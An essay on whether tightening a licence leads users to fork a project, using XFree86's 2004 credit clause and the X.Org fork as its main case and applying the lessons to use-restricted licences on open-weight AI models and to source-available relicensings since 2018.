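# Do licence changes cause forks? XFree86 in 2004 and use-restricted licences on open-weight AI models

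## Licences, forks and model weights

A steward is the person, company or foundation that controls a project's official releases and chooses their licence. Stewards sometimes tighten the licence on something other people already depend on, and those people must then decide what to do about the next release. The best-known case in free software is XFree86, the program that drew windows and handled the keyboard and mouse on most Linux desktops. In 2004 the XFree86 Project added a credit requirement to its licence. Linux distributions (organisations that assemble and ship complete Linux systems) refused the new version and moved to a fork, the X.Org Server. A fork is a separately governed continuation of a project from an earlier copy, meant to replace or compete with the original.

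Developers of AI models also change their licences. The XFree86 case suggests that if the terms get tighter, users will continue from the last version released under the old terms. Whether they do depends partly on copyright law and partly on how a file of trained parameters differs from source code.

### What a licence grants

Copyright gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A licence is the author's permission for other people to do some of these things, usually on conditions, and anyone who breaks the conditions can lose it. Free-software licences mostly affect people who distribute copies. Under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), for instance, people must accept the licence to modify or distribute a program, but not to receive or run it. Distributors therefore have more reason than desktop users to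 read a new licence closely.

Permissive licences attach very few conditions. XFree86's original licence, a close relative of the widely used MIT licence, let anyone use, modify, distribute and sell the software as long as copies kept the copyright and permission notice. It also barred the use of the project's name in advertising without authorisation. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), the other common permissive licence, requires distributors to include a copy of the licence, mark changed files and keep existing notices, but lets them put "additional or different license terms" on their own modifications. A company can improve permissively licensed code and sell the result on closed terms. The project's steward can also easily put stricter terms on its own next release.

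Copyleft licences close off that route for anyone who builds on somebody else's code. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes the method as claiming copyright and then granting the usual freedoms on condition that anyone who redistributes the program, changed or not, passes them on. The General Public License (GPL) is the main example. Anyone who distributes a modified GPL program must license the whole of it under the GPL and may not add "further restrictions". Version 2, which was current in 2004, had the same ban.

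That ban causes GPL-incompatibility. If a component's licence contains a condition that the GPL lacks, a distributor who merges the component into a GPL program cannot satisfy both licences, because one requires the condition and the other forbids adding it. The distributor can still ship the two as separate programs on one disc, since the GPL treats that as a mere aggregate of separate works. Version 3 also relaxed the rule slightly by letting authors require the preservation of "reasonable legal notices or author attributions" in material they add.

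A new licence on version 2 normally doesn't affect version 1, because the old permission still covers the copies that the steward released under it. Apache 2.0 makes its copyright grant "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and GPL version 3 makes its grant irrevocable for the term of copyright, provided that the user meets the conditions. The MIT text contains neither word, but stewards have treated such grants as still in force. The XFree86 Project's *XFree86® Licenses* page still applies the old licence to release 4.3.99.902 and everything before it. This is only a default, because a steward can draft a licence that changes the terms for old copies. Without this default, nobody could lawfully fork a project in protest at a new licence.

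### Behavioural, commercial and credit conditions

People often call a model licence "use-restricted" without distinguishing between conditions that fall on quite different users.

A behavioural restriction forbids certain uses, whoever the user is. The Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, are the usual example. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes them as licences that allow access and modification but restrict behaviour to prevent harmful applications. The licence of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, quoted in Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), bans using the model to harass people or to spread verifiably false information in order to harm others. RAIL terms also apply to derived models, so a developer who fine-tunes a RAIL model and republishes it under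 a licence without the restrictions breaks the original terms.

Commercial restrictions depend on who the user is or what the user earns. Some licences, such as the Creative Commons "NC" family, forbid all commercial use. By contrast, Meta's Llama 3 requires a separate licence only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), so the clause affects only a handful of firms.

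XFree86's new condition was a credit clause, which requires an acknowledgement of the original developer but leaves people free to do what they like with the product. Distributors who shipped end-user documentation had to include a sentence beginning "This product includes software developed by The XFree86 Project", in the same place and form as other third-party acknowledgements, or put the sentence in the software itself. The XFree86 Project explained in its notes that a distributor who printed no such acknowledgements for anyone else did not have to print this one. On a Debian mailing list, Don Armstrong agreed that shipping the licence text and calling it documentation might be enough, though he was wary of relying on such ambiguous wording.

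So the direct burden was about one line of text. The more serious objection was that requiring this line was a further restriction, which made the code incompatible with the GPL. The XFree86 Project denied this, saying the new release was as compatible as earlier ones.

The G7 digital and technology ministers' statement on AI openness (2026) defines use restrictions as commercial, geographical or use-case limits on how people may use a model. XFree86's credit clause set no such limits, and most of the trouble came from its interaction with a second licence, though people cite the case to show how users react to restrictions. Model users can seldom run into the same problem, because a program that only calls a model does not usually incorporate it. The closest equivalent is a developer merging two models with conflicting licences.

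Many model licences combine different kinds of restriction. Llama 3's combines the user threshold with a ban on using the model to improve competing models. That ban applies to every user, so it has the form of a behavioural restriction, though its purpose is commercial. Classifying licences by name cannot separate these terms. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, for example, puts the Llama and Gemma licences in a class of their own, apart from both RAIL and non-commercial licences.

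### What a weights file is

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the network's predictions on the training data. When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file. Anyone with that file, a fairly short program that performs the operations and a big enough computer can run the model without the training data.

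The file also allows a good deal of modification without that data. A developer can fine-tune the model, which means resuming training on a smaller set of new examples, or train it further on a large body of new text. Developers can sometimes merge two models with the same layout by averaging their weights. Rounding the weights to fewer digits compresses the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. All of these produce a derivative model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the definition of a derivative is much vaguer than in software, since it could also include a new model trained on the old one's outputs.

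Outsiders cannot repeat the original training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, notes that open weights come without the training code or the full dataset. Outsiders with enough money can still train released weights a long way past their starting point, so the Initiative goes too far when it concludes that outside contributions amount to "superficial fine-tuning rather than in-depth improvements". But they cannot remove a bad batch of documents from the original data and run the process again. Both Apache 2.0 and the GPL define source code as the preferred form for making modifications. Unlike someone who copies a program's source, someone who copies weights gets only the product of the developers' work and not the material they edit.

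The gap widens with each release. Version 2 of a program is usually version 1 with edits, so a group that forks version 1 already has most of version 2. Minor releases of a model often continue training from an existing file, but a new generation usually comes from a new training run. The developer may change the number of layers, or the vocabulary of word fragments into which the model splits text, and then the old weights no longer fit the new layout. The old weights are therefore usually not an early draft of the new model. Their holder cannot rewrite the steward's improvements one at a time, as programmers can, and has to pay for training to catch up.

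The term "open-weight" usually describes a model whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence allows. The G7 ministers reserve "Open Weights AI" for models under an open-source licence and call the rest "Weights Available AI", a distinction the Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft. A model that moves from Apache 2.0 to a licence with a revenue cap is still open-weight in the usual sense, but no longer counts as "Open Weights AI" under the G7's definition.

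A licence on weights may also have no copyright behind it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are largely not copyrightable, in which case a copyright licence has little to grant or withhold. The terms might still work as a contract, but a contract binds only those who dealt with the developer, not someone who gets the file from a third party. Chae and colleagues also think copyright in weights is unlikely, but note that no court has settled the point. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, even though people were openly using image models to make intimate pictures of others without their consent.

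### Five responses to a tighter licence

An invented example shows what a downstream user can do. A company called Wren releases a speech-to-text model, Wren 1, under Apache 2.0. A year later it releases Wren 2, which is more accurate, under a licence that requires any business with revenue above $10 million to sign a paid agreement. A captioning firm with revenue of $30 million has built its product on Wren 1. It has five options:

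- Fork: the firm and two others set up a new project, train the Wren 1 weights further and publish the results under a new name, for people who would otherwise use Wren 2.
- Freeze: the firm goes on running Wren 1 and does not develop it.
- Switch: the firm replaces Wren with a different developer's model.
- Accept: the firm signs the agreement and pays. A business below the threshold accepts simply by using Wren 2 on its terms.
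- Ignore: the firm downloads Wren 2, builds it into the product and does not contact Wren.

A user who adopts someone else's continuation of Wren 1 belongs under "fork", even though the steward has changed. Switching means leaving the lineage altogether. If the firm only fine-tunes Wren 1 on lecture recordings for its own product, it has made a derivative model rather than a fork, because it offers nobody a replacement for Wren 2. This distinction is easy to miss in data because the code-hosting site GitHub calls any personal copy of a project a "fork".

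The firm might also combine responses, freezing for a year while it tests alternatives and then switching. Forking and freezing both depend on the old licence remaining in force, while switching requires an alternative, which is usually available for models. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on the hosting site Hugging Face in January 2026 carried permissive licences, compared with 17.8% that had custom licences with use policies.

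### What would count as evidence

The prediction drawn from XFree86 is that users will refuse the new terms and that they will do so by forking the project. If many users instead switched to an alternative after a licence change, that would support the first claim but count against the second.

Good evidence for a fork would be a project that starts from the last copy under the old terms, gives the licence as its reason, keeps publishing releases and draws users away from the steward. An announcement alone is weak evidence because it takes almost no effort. If users take up the new release at about the usual rate, the prediction fails for that case, whether they are accepting the terms or ignoring them. Download counts don't show which they are doing, so evidence of acceptance has to come from signed agreements or public statements, and evidence that users are ignoring the terms has to come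 from products that visibly break them.

Freezing is hard to establish as well. People keep old versions for many reasons, such as the work of testing a new one, and automated systems keep downloading whichever file they were set up to fetch. Continued use of Wren 1 shows a response to the licence only if its users would otherwise have upgraded. The best comparison is with a similar release whose licence did not change. A stronger rival model may also appear in the same month as the new licence, and users who switch to it might have left even if the licence had not changed.

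Comparing the firms a new licence condition covers with those it exempts can help show whether the condition made firms leave. A condition that applies only above a revenue threshold gives small firms no direct reason to leave. If they leave at the same rate as large firms, either they distrust what the steward will do next or they are leaving for some reason other than the licence.

People remember the licence changes that led to a fork and forget the ones that users quietly accepted. An estimate of how often tightening a licence leads to a fork therefore has to start from a list of licence changes rather than a list of forks.

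## XFree86's licence change and the fork of 2004

The X Window System draws windows on most Unix-like computers. Applications send requests in a standard format, the X protocol, to a separate program called the X server, which draws on the screen and sends back key presses and mouse movements. Most applications build those requests with a shared library called Xlib. XFree86 was a free implementation of the whole system: the server, drivers for graphics cards, Xlib and other client libraries, and small utilities such as a terminal window and a clock.

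David Dawes and three other programmers started XFree86 in 1992 to fix an X server for PCs. By 2003, virtually every major Linux distribution, several commercial Unixes and the BSDs (free operating systems descended from Berkeley's version of Unix) used it, according to Internet News' *With Release, X.Org Seals Fate of XFree86* (2004). Most users received XFree86 as part of an operating system, so a distributor that declined a new release kept that release from nearly all of its users.

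XFree86 had itself faced a licence change in 1998. The Open Group, the industry consortium that then published the official X source code, began charging a fee to those who earned revenue from its new release, X11R6.4. The XFree86 Project (1998) stated its opposition about a week later. That May, Debian's *XFree86 Announces Position on X11R6.4 Licensing* (1998) reported that the project was continuing to develop from X11R6.3, the last code on the old terms. In September, as Richard Stallman recounts in the GNU Project's *The X Window System Trap*, The Open Group went back to the old licence. The most important user of the code had refused the new terms, and The Open Group gave way before anyone needed a permanent fork.

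### The quarrels of 2003

Developers were complaining about XFree86's management well before the 2004 licence change. A small Core Team decided who could change the source code. The project accepted patches slowly, rarely admitted new developers and could not issue a new driver without re-releasing the whole package. It also did little testing on machines other than PCs. In March 2003 the Core Team expelled Keith Packard, a prominent X developer, for privately seeking support for a fork, though Packard denied that this was his aim. In April, according to P. Oscar Boykin's chronology for OSNews, Packard and Red Hat's Mike Harris held a teleconference about opening up X development.

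Some people tried to work around the project. Packard moved his development to freedesktop.org, which hosts shared software for free desktops, and wrote a new X server there. In August 2003 another group announced Xouvert, a fork of XFree86 with a more open way of working, but almost nothing came of it. Boykin noted that Xouvert made a first release in December but had no ready-to-run version and little activity on its mailing list. An X.Org developer, commenting on the news site LWN under *X.Org Foundation releases X Window System X11R6.7* (2004), wrote that Xouvert had mainly lain idle since converting its revision-control system.

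The developers of Cygwin/X, a port of XFree86 to Windows, left the parent project in October 2003 because they could not get their patches into it. Their section of the *Release Notes for X11R6.7.0* (2004) attributes the break to "a lack of support from the XFree86 project" and reports that the number of their developers who could commit code directly rose from zero to six afterwards.

On 30 December Dawes announced that the Core Team had disbanded. In January freedesktop.org published separate packages of the XFree86 client libraries, which Boykin considered in some ways the most significant development of the year because the code was ready to use. On 22 January former XFree86 developers and the body that looked after the X standards formed the X.Org Foundation, which offered membership to anyone who had contributed to development. None of the large Linux distributions had yet dropped XFree86.

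### Licence 1.1

Dawes announced the new licence a week later, on 29 January, and said the reason for it was credit. The project had long told people that they could do what they liked with the code "except claim that you wrote it". Dawes (2004) argued in *Announcement* that the old licence enforced this well enough for source code but not for binaries, the compiled files that computers run. The XFree86 Project later explained that the old text referred only to "the Software", which many people took to mean source code, so a company that shipped only binaries might leave the notices out.

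The new licence applied only to files whose copyright the XFree86 Project itself held, and at first only to the core components and the files with no list of authors. Dawes said the project would relicense the remaining files only with their authors' permission. A draft of the licence would go into the third release candidate (a near-final version put out for testing) for version 4.4.0, and the licence would take full effect with 4.4.0 itself. The second release candidate, known as RC2 or 4.3.99.902, had come out on 19 December 2003 and was therefore the last code wholly under the old terms.

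Version 1.1 kept the permission to use, modify, distribute and sell the software but attached four numbered conditions. Condition 1 requires source copies to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Condition 2 requires binary copies to reproduce the notices "in the same place and form as other copyright, license and disclaimer information". Condition 4 repeats the old ban on using the project's name in advertising.

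Most of the argument concerned condition 3, the credit clause, under which any end-user documentation "must include the following acknowledgment". The required sentence names the XFree86 Project, gives its web address and ends "and its contributors".

Dawes presented the change as settled, though he invited contributors to report errors and omissions in the draft and to put similar terms on their own code. Juliusz Chroboczek complained on a NetBSD mailing list that Dawes had not consulted contributors outside the board. Jim Gettys, one of the original creators of X, told Internet News that Dawes was legally entitled to change the licence but had done so over the objections of most X developers.

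### Why one line of credit conflicted with the GPL

Paul Cannon set out the problem for Debian the day after the announcement, in *XFree86 license difficulties* (2004). He compared condition 3 with the advertising clause in the original BSD licence, which required an acknowledgement of the University of California in all advertising that mentioned the software. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) already regarded that clause as GPL-incompatible, and Cannon thought that the same reasoning applied to XFree86's. It runs as follows:

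1. A developer copies code under licence 1.1 into a GPL program and distributes the result.
2. The GPL requires the developer to license the whole program under the GPL, including the copied part. Recipients may then redistribute it without printing any particular sentence in the manual.
3. Licence 1.1 permits redistribution of the copied part only if the documentation or the software carries the acknowledgement.
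4. The developer therefore has to pass that requirement on to recipients. Section 6 of GPL version 2 forbids anyone to impose "any further restrictions" on the rights it gives them.
5. Passing on the requirement breaks the GPL, and dropping it breaks licence 1.1. The developer cannot lawfully distribute the combined program at all.

The conflict mattered much more to distributors than to people running the software on their own computers, as is usual with free-software licences. Bevan Bennett (2004) told worried Fedora users in *XFree86 License Change* that the change would affect them only through what their distributors could legally supply.

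The amount of software the conflict could affect depended on linking, which connects a program to the libraries it uses. The FSF holds that a program linked to a GPL library is a derived work, so its distributor must license the whole combination under the GPL. Almost every graphical program links to Xlib. If Xlib came under licence 1.1, and if the XFree86 Project took the same view of linking as the FSF, nobody could distribute a program that used both Xlib and a GPL library. Cannon's example was Qt, the library the KDE desktop uses to build windows and menus. In that case, Debian could not have shipped Qt.

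The XFree86 Project avoided this outcome by not applying the new licence to the client libraries. Sven Luther (2004), in *Re: XFree86 is changing their license*, told Debian on 14 February that this seemed to be the plan, though he was still waiting for official confirmation. In a follow-up he quoted the project's new FAQ, which said that "The 1.1 license is not GPL-compatible" and gave this as the reason for exempting client-side libraries. The XFree86 Project's *License Classifications*, part of the documentation for 4.4.0, confirms that those libraries stayed GPL-compatible, apart from three 3D graphics libraries that contained code under an older incompatible licence from Silicon Graphics. Some press coverage missed the exemption. Proffitt, in *XFree86 License Causes Distros to Rethink Plans*, wrongly reported that the new terms applied whenever anyone used the Xlib files.

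The new licence therefore applied mainly to the X server, a separate program that applications reach through the X protocol rather than by linking. Distributors can ship such a program alongside GPL software as a mere aggregate. Torrey Lyons, who worked on the Mac OS X version and opposed the change, wrote in *Re: XFree86 4.4.0 licensing issues* that GPL-incompatible code in the server was "not a practical problem anyway, although it may be a political one" (Lyons, 2004). He was answering a request that Mac developers stop contributing. Luther largely agreed, and left Debian's licence specialists to decide whether the clause met its free-software guidelines. He also asked whether any GPL projects reused source code from the relicensed files, but doubted that this was really a problem.

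At least one GPL developer thought the new licence was a practical problem. Benjamin Herrenschmidt maintained graphics drivers in the Linux kernel, which is under the GPL, and regularly ported code from XFree86's drivers because graphics card makers helped to maintain those. He told Dawes that an incompatible licence would cut him off from his main source of code and information. This was the clearest practical case against the new terms, because copying source between drivers raises none of the doubts about linking. The damage still depended on who held the copyright in each driver, since files under other people's names kept their existing licences.

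Dawes (2004) replied on 30 January, in *Re: Announcement*, without telling Herrenschmidt whether the new licence was GPL-compatible. He had looked through the kernel drivers and found very few XFree86 licence notices. He wrote that either the kernel contained little XFree86 code, so the change hardly mattered, or some kernel authors had already broken the old licence by removing the notices. In the second case, they had been ignoring the mildest terms XFree86 ever used, which supported his complaint that contributors were not getting their due.

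The FSF considers licence 1.1 incompatible with version 2 of the GPL but compatible with version 3, which has a looser rule on attribution but was not published until 2007.

### Whether XFree86 was singled out

Dawes thought the distributors were inconsistent. In a message that Internet News quoted, he said they had chosen to "discriminate against XFree86" after years of shipping other software under "similar or more onerous" licences.

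The XFree86 Project took part of its new licence's wording from Apache licence 1.1, which covered the widely used Apache web server. The FSF's *Various Licenses and Comments about Them* lists that licence as GPL-incompatible, along with the original BSD licence and the XFree86 1.1 licence. The FSF discouraged developers from using the Apache 1.1 and original BSD licences for new software, but said there was no reason to avoid existing programs released under them.

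XFree86's source tree already contained a mix of licences. The XFree86 Project's *Licenses* (2004), compiled for 4.4.0, lists the original BSD licence with its advertising clause among dozens of notices from contributors and companies. Debian's Branden Robinson searched the 4.3.0 source for BSD-style terms and found several files that were incompatible with the GPL, some of them years old. Most were peripheral, such as a documentation generator and a routine for decompressing old font files. Robinson accepted that XFree86 had probably never cared about GPL compatibility, but he argued that the existing conflicts were few enough to clean up and that the new licence would put a similar one into the core of the project.

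That answers the claim that nothing had changed, but it doesn't explain why distributors tolerated the condition in a web server but not in an X server. Both were separate programs that distributors could lawfully ship beside GPL software. Of the three remaining differences, only the reuse of driver code was a direct legal conflict. The others were the fear that the clause would spread to more files and the fact that XFree86 was adding a condition to code that people already had without it.

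### Refusal and freeze

Mandrake, a Linux distribution popular on desktops, was the first to refuse XFree86 4.4. On 16 February its main developer announced that the development version would go back to 4.3 because of the licence. Linzer (2004), in *Mandrake Blocked By XFree86 4.4 License*, reports that contributors asked for a justification, and that many pointed to features of 4.4 they couldn't do without, including support for fairly common hardware. Two days later Collins (2004), in *XFree86 4.4*, listed Red Hat, Debian, Gentoo and OpenBSD as refusing too.

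They gave different reasons. Harris of Red Hat said the licence seemed meant to restrict existing freedom without any technical or other gain. He added that Red Hat planned to take the client libraries from freedesktop.org but had not yet chosen a server. Daniel Stone said that Debian would ship nothing under licence 1.1, "full stop". Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, told his users that the project would skip or rewrite any new code from Dawes. "This is final; if that license stands, there will be forking," he wrote, as Proffitt reported. He objected that Dawes called the licence a standard BSD one but refused to use Berkeley's wording, and that the licence made free software less free for the sake of credit. OpenBSD is not a GPL project, and he did not base his objection on GPL compatibility.

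NetBSD, a close relative of OpenBSD, accepted the new terms. Its developers debated them in March, after 4.4.0 came out on 29 February. Martin Husemann (2004), in *Re: XFree86 4.4.0 has been released*, pointed out that NetBSD had always acknowledged XFree86 prominently, and that anyone redistributing the system would just add one more line to an existing list. NetBSD's own licence contained an advertising clause, so Perry Metzger (2004), in *Re: XFree86 4.4.0*, thought it would be "rather odd" to refuse a licence that was no worse. Frederick Bruckman (2004), in the same thread as Husemann, called the controversy a "weak excuse" for freedesktop.org and X.Org to attack a competitor.

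The table shows what each distributor did. Cygwin/X is included because it left before the licence changed.

| Distributor | Before the change | Last XFree86 code it stayed on | Move to X.Org |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandrake | 4.3 in releases, 4.4 in the development version | 4.3, in version 10.0 | After 10.0 |
| Red Hat (Fedora) | 4.3 | 4.3, in test versions of Fedora Core 2 | May 2004, with Fedora Core 2 |
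| Debian | 4.3 in the development branch | Old-licence code, up to and including version 3.1 (2005) | After 3.1 |
| Gentoo | 4.3 | 4.3 | After X.Org's first release in April 2004 |
| OpenBSD | XFree86 under the old licence | 4.4 RC2, in versions 3.5 and 3.6 | After 3.6 |
| NetBSD | XFree86 | No freeze: shipped 4.5.0 under licence 1.1 | Default on several types of machine from version 5.0; removed the XFree86 source in 2015 |
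| Cygwin/X | XFree86, until October 2003 | None | By April 2004 |

A distributor that froze on 4.3 kept code from February 2003 and gave up a year of new drivers. One that froze on 4.4 RC2 got nearly everything in 4.4, because the final version came out only ten weeks later. For example, 4.3 did not work with Nvidia's GeForce FX 5700 graphics card, but X.Org's first release, built on RC2, supported it.

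The freezes also varied in length. Fedora users were on X.Org three months after the refusals. Debian welcomed the new foundation just as warmly in April 2004, but its next stable release, more than a year later, still contained XFree86. Treating Debian's endorsement as its switch to the fork would therefore date the move much too early.

### The X.Org release

The X.Org Foundation published X11R6.7.0 on 6 April 2004, 68 days after Dawes's announcement. Its developers merged RC2 with X11R6.6, the last official X release, and added fixes and newer versions of several libraries. The *Release Notes for X11R6.7.0* state that the release contains no files under the new licence, and warn that the foundation might be unable to use later XFree86 work.

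Moving to the new server took little effort. To respect XFree86's trademark, the developers renamed the server, its configuration file and its tools, but the new server looked for the old configuration file if it couldn't find one under the new name. It could also load driver modules built for XFree86. Applications used the same protocol as before and needed no changes.

Many of the people making the decisions were involved in both the new project and the companies that would distribute its software. The interim board had nine members, including Kevin Martin of Red Hat and Egbert Eich of SUSE, another large Linux distributor. Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Sun were sponsors. Red Hat had already committed to shipping the release in Fedora Core 2 when *X.Org Foundation releases X Window System X11R6.7* announced it. The new project therefore started with distribution, money and developers, which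 Xouvert never had.

A participant on the X.Org mailing list doubted that the fork had enough people to match XFree86's quality. Stone (2004) replied in *Re: Xfree86 4.4 vs Xorg Wrap-up* that he thought the fork had better resources than XFree86. Later releases support his view. In December 2005 the X.Org Foundation announced X11R7.0, which split the system into separate modules, as XFree86's critics had wanted since 2003, along with a release in the old single-package form. More than fifty volunteers had contributed, according to *Landmark version X11R7.0 released today with X11R6.9 by the X.Org Foundation*.

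XFree86 continued to publish releases for years after losing nearly all its users. By July 2004, *The Cautionary Tale of XFree86* (Wheeler, 2004) described the project as "abandoned by nearly all". The project published version 4.5.0 in March 2005, still under licence 1.1, and another release in each of the next three years. The last, 4.8.0, came out on 15 December 2008, and the last change to the source code followed in May 2009. The reference site LINFO suggested that the developers might have received more credit if they had kept the old licence and XFree86 had remained the mainstream version.

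### How much the licence caused

X.Org was a fork of XFree86, and its developers left out the relicensed files because of the new licence. It is harder to establish whether distributors would have stayed with XFree86 if Dawes had not changed the licence.

The X.Org Foundation already existed a week before XFree86 announced its new licence, so the licence cannot have caused the foundation's creation unless the founders knew what was coming. These dates do not fit the account in Internet News, which gave licensing as one of the issues that led a breakaway group to form the foundation. The freedesktop.org libraries, Packard's server and Cygwin/X's departure also came before the announcement.

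But founding an organisation did not commit Red Hat or Debian to using its software. XFree86 had used earlier X.Org releases as a partial source, repackaging them with its own drivers. A month after the foundation was formed, and even after the February refusals, Boykin, a well-informed observer, saw three possible outcomes: XFree86 might restore the old licence, each distributor might maintain its own version, or a new project might manage a fork. Boykin evidently did not regard X.Org's replacement of XFree86 as settled.

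The timing is good evidence that the licence itself had an effect. Distributors had put up with slow patches and closed decision-making for at least a year, and Xouvert had offered them a fork based on those complaints alone, but none of the big distributors adopted it. Five of them then rejected XFree86's next release within about three days, all citing the licence. Xouvert is an imperfect comparison because it had no well-known X developers and never produced a usable server, but it does show that discontent with XFree86 did not guarantee a fork's success.

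NetBSD's developers had access to the same code as OpenBSD's and heard the same complaints about Dawes, but they did not find the credit clause objectionable and kept shipping XFree86 for years. OpenBSD's leader did object, and the project froze its version of XFree86 at once. GPL compatibility was not decisive for either project. Each judged the clause by its own idea of an acceptable licence. This supports the view that the licence mattered, but weakens the usual explanation that GPL incompatibility forced distributors to abandon XFree86.

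There is also good evidence that the licence change was only the last of several grievances. Martin Michlmayr, then Debian's elected leader, told Internet News that XFree86's members had been unwilling to change their processes, and that most vendors decided "enough is enough" when the licence changed. Gettys likewise complained of a series of decisions made without proper consultation or means of appeal. He sat on X.Org's board, so he had an interest in presenting the fork as a victory for open governance. Michlmayr had less reason to play down the licence, since Debian takes licensing more seriously than almost any other distributor.

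The exemption for the client libraries is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On 14 February Luther described it only as an apparent plan. Mandrake refused on the 16th and the others over the next two days, so they may have decided before they knew of it. By the 18th Lyons was describing the exemption as a fact, as were the project's published answers. The refusals stood, even though the exemption had removed the conflict that would have made much of the desktop undistributable. The remaining problems concerned reused source code and precedent. Distributors may have preferred a simple ban to checking licences file by file. They could also have taken 4.4.0 and replaced the affected files, which would have been worth the trouble if they had trusted XFree86 as a steward. Few people seem to have argued for this, which suggests that distributors lacked that trust.

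Some distributors and developers also followed the others. Lyons thought in February that 4.4.0 would still be useful on Mac OS X and that packagers could easily meet the credit clause. He was replying to Dave Schroeder, who said he had little interest in the licence but feared that Mac users would suffer if everyone else abandoned XFree86 and they did not. Lyons agreed the concern was valid, and in April he publicly welcomed the X.Org release. Once the largest distributors had refused the new terms, even people who found them acceptable had reason to leave.

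The split was already under way when the licence changed, and each may have contributed to the other. In a thread that includes White's *XFree86 gone from Fedora Core* (2004), William Quarles wondered whether X.Org had provoked the licence change by republishing RC2. It had not, because X.Org published that code more than two months after Dawes changed the terms. But the freedesktop.org packages of XFree86's libraries predated the change, and Dawes wanted more credit from people who redistributed his project's work. No document shows that he was reacting to those packages.

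On balance, the licence best explains why so many distributors left at the same time, while the earlier quarrel explains why they had an alternative and made so little effort to stay. XFree86's response afterwards also mattered. The Open Group ended the 1998 freeze by restoring the old terms, and XFree86 could have tried the same in February 2004, but Dawes told Internet News that he thought the project could survive only with the new licence.

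The two readings lead to different predictions. If the licence was sufficient by itself, then a single required sentence was enough to destroy a dominant project, and much heavier restrictions, such as a revenue threshold on an AI model, ought to produce forks regularly. If it was only the last of several causes, a similar change in a project with contented developers and no successor might produce only complaints. The 1998 case favours the second reading. The Open Group's fee was a heavier burden than a credit line, but it did not cause a fork. XFree86 stayed on the older code, and The Open Group later withdrew the fee.

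### Conditions to look for elsewhere

The X.Org Foundation put the number of X users at more than 30 million, but a handful of distributors determined which server most Linux users would run. The distributors' developers knew one another from shared mailing lists and could coordinate in a week. If thousands of firms each choose their own version, one firm's refusal changes little, and a fork has to win users one at a time.

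These gatekeepers also faced a legal risk, because they publicly redistributed a great deal of GPL software written by other people, and any copyright holder who suspected a breach could inspect what they shipped. The new licence's conflict with the GPL was smaller than many of them believed, but their own policies required them to take it seriously. A company that runs software internally is much less exposed. In other cases, it matters whether a new term conflicts with an obligation the user already owes to someone else, because that is a stronger reason to refuse than dislike of the term.

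A successor organisation was already in place when it was needed, with a board, sponsors, working libraries and a claim to the official X standards. Experienced developers were also willing to leave with the code. Packard and Gettys had helped to design parts of the system, and Red Hat and SUSE already employed people who could maintain it. These developers could start from RC2 and continue much as before. Without them, the right to copy the last release under the old licence would have given distributors little more than a frozen version of the code.

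Finally, XFree86 had no rival product. Desktop applications needed an X server, and in February 2004 Lyons considered XFree86 the only project close to having one ready to release. Packard's new server was still experimental. Distributors who rejected the licence could not switch to another supplier. The old drivers would soon lack support for new graphics cards, so if XFree86 kept its new terms, somebody had to continue developing the old code. Where users can switch to a comparable product, they may reject a licence just as firmly without anyone forking the original.

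## Software licence changes since 2018 and how often a fork followed

XFree86's licence change is famous because a fork followed it, so the case can't show how often that happens. The best lists of licence changes, including those that no fork followed, cover the years since 2018, when several software companies began to stop releasing their products under open-source licences.

MongoDB, which makes the database of the same name, started this wave in October 2018 by switching from the AGPL to the Server Side Public License (SSPL). The AGPL is a variant of the GPL that requires anyone who runs a modified version as a network service to offer its users the source code. Under the SSPL, a company that sells the program as a service must publish all the software it uses to run that service, which for a cloud provider such as Amazon is much like a ban on selling it. Other companies chose the Business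 Source License (BSL) or a similar licence, which lets anyone read the code but restricts certain commercial uses, typically offering a competing service.

The Open Source Initiative recognises none of these as open-source licences, and people usually call them "source-available". In practice they restrict commercial use by a fairly small number of firms. Most people who run the program for their own purposes can keep using it as before.

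### Counting changes and forks

Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that vendors had moved from open-source to source-available licences since 2018. She found five lasting forks:

- OpenSearch and OpenSearch Dashboards continued Elasticsearch, a search engine, and Kibana, which displays its data. Elastic had relicensed both in February 2021.
- OpenTofu and OpenBao continued Terraform, which sets up cloud servers from configuration files, and Vault, which stores passwords and keys. HashiCorp had relicensed both in August 2023.
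- Valkey continued Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, after the company of the same name relicensed it in March 2024.

The five forks therefore came from three decisions by three companies. The rate by project is 5 out of 18, or 28%. The rate by decision depends on whether products that a company relicensed together have separate entries among the 18. If Elastic and HashiCorp have two entries each, the list represents 16 decisions and the rate is 3 out of 16, or 19%. If every company has one entry, the rate is 3 out of 18, or 17%. HashiCorp also relicensed other products, such as Vagrant, and any further entries for them would reduce the number of decisions and raise the rate.

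Foster's total comes from a dataset maintained by CHAOSS, a group that develops measures of open-source project health. The dataset grew out of an online discussion, *List of open source projects that have been relicensed*, in which people suggested examples from memory. One person named all of HashiCorp's projects together, another named the single product Akka, and others pointed to existing lists. People are more likely to remember a licence change that caused an uproar, so the list probably misses quiet changes and overstates how often forks follow.

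Dmitrenko (2026), in *Why Memory Components Fail*, avoided part of this problem by starting from the software. He selected 105 widely used projects in data infrastructure and AI tooling, mainly from popularity rankings and foundation membership lists, and recorded what happened to each between 2018 and May 2026. Fifteen of them made 16 moves to source-available licences. He also recorded four forks, OpenSearch, OpenTofu, Valkey and Trino, but Trino came from a dispute over the governance of its parent project, Presto.

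Both counts omit at least one fork. Lightbend moved Akka, a toolkit for writing programs that do many things at once, to the BSL in 2022, and other developers continued the last Apache-licensed version as Apache Pekko. Dmitrenko's catalogue already includes Lightbend's licence change, so counting Pekko would raise the number of forks but not the number of licence changes.

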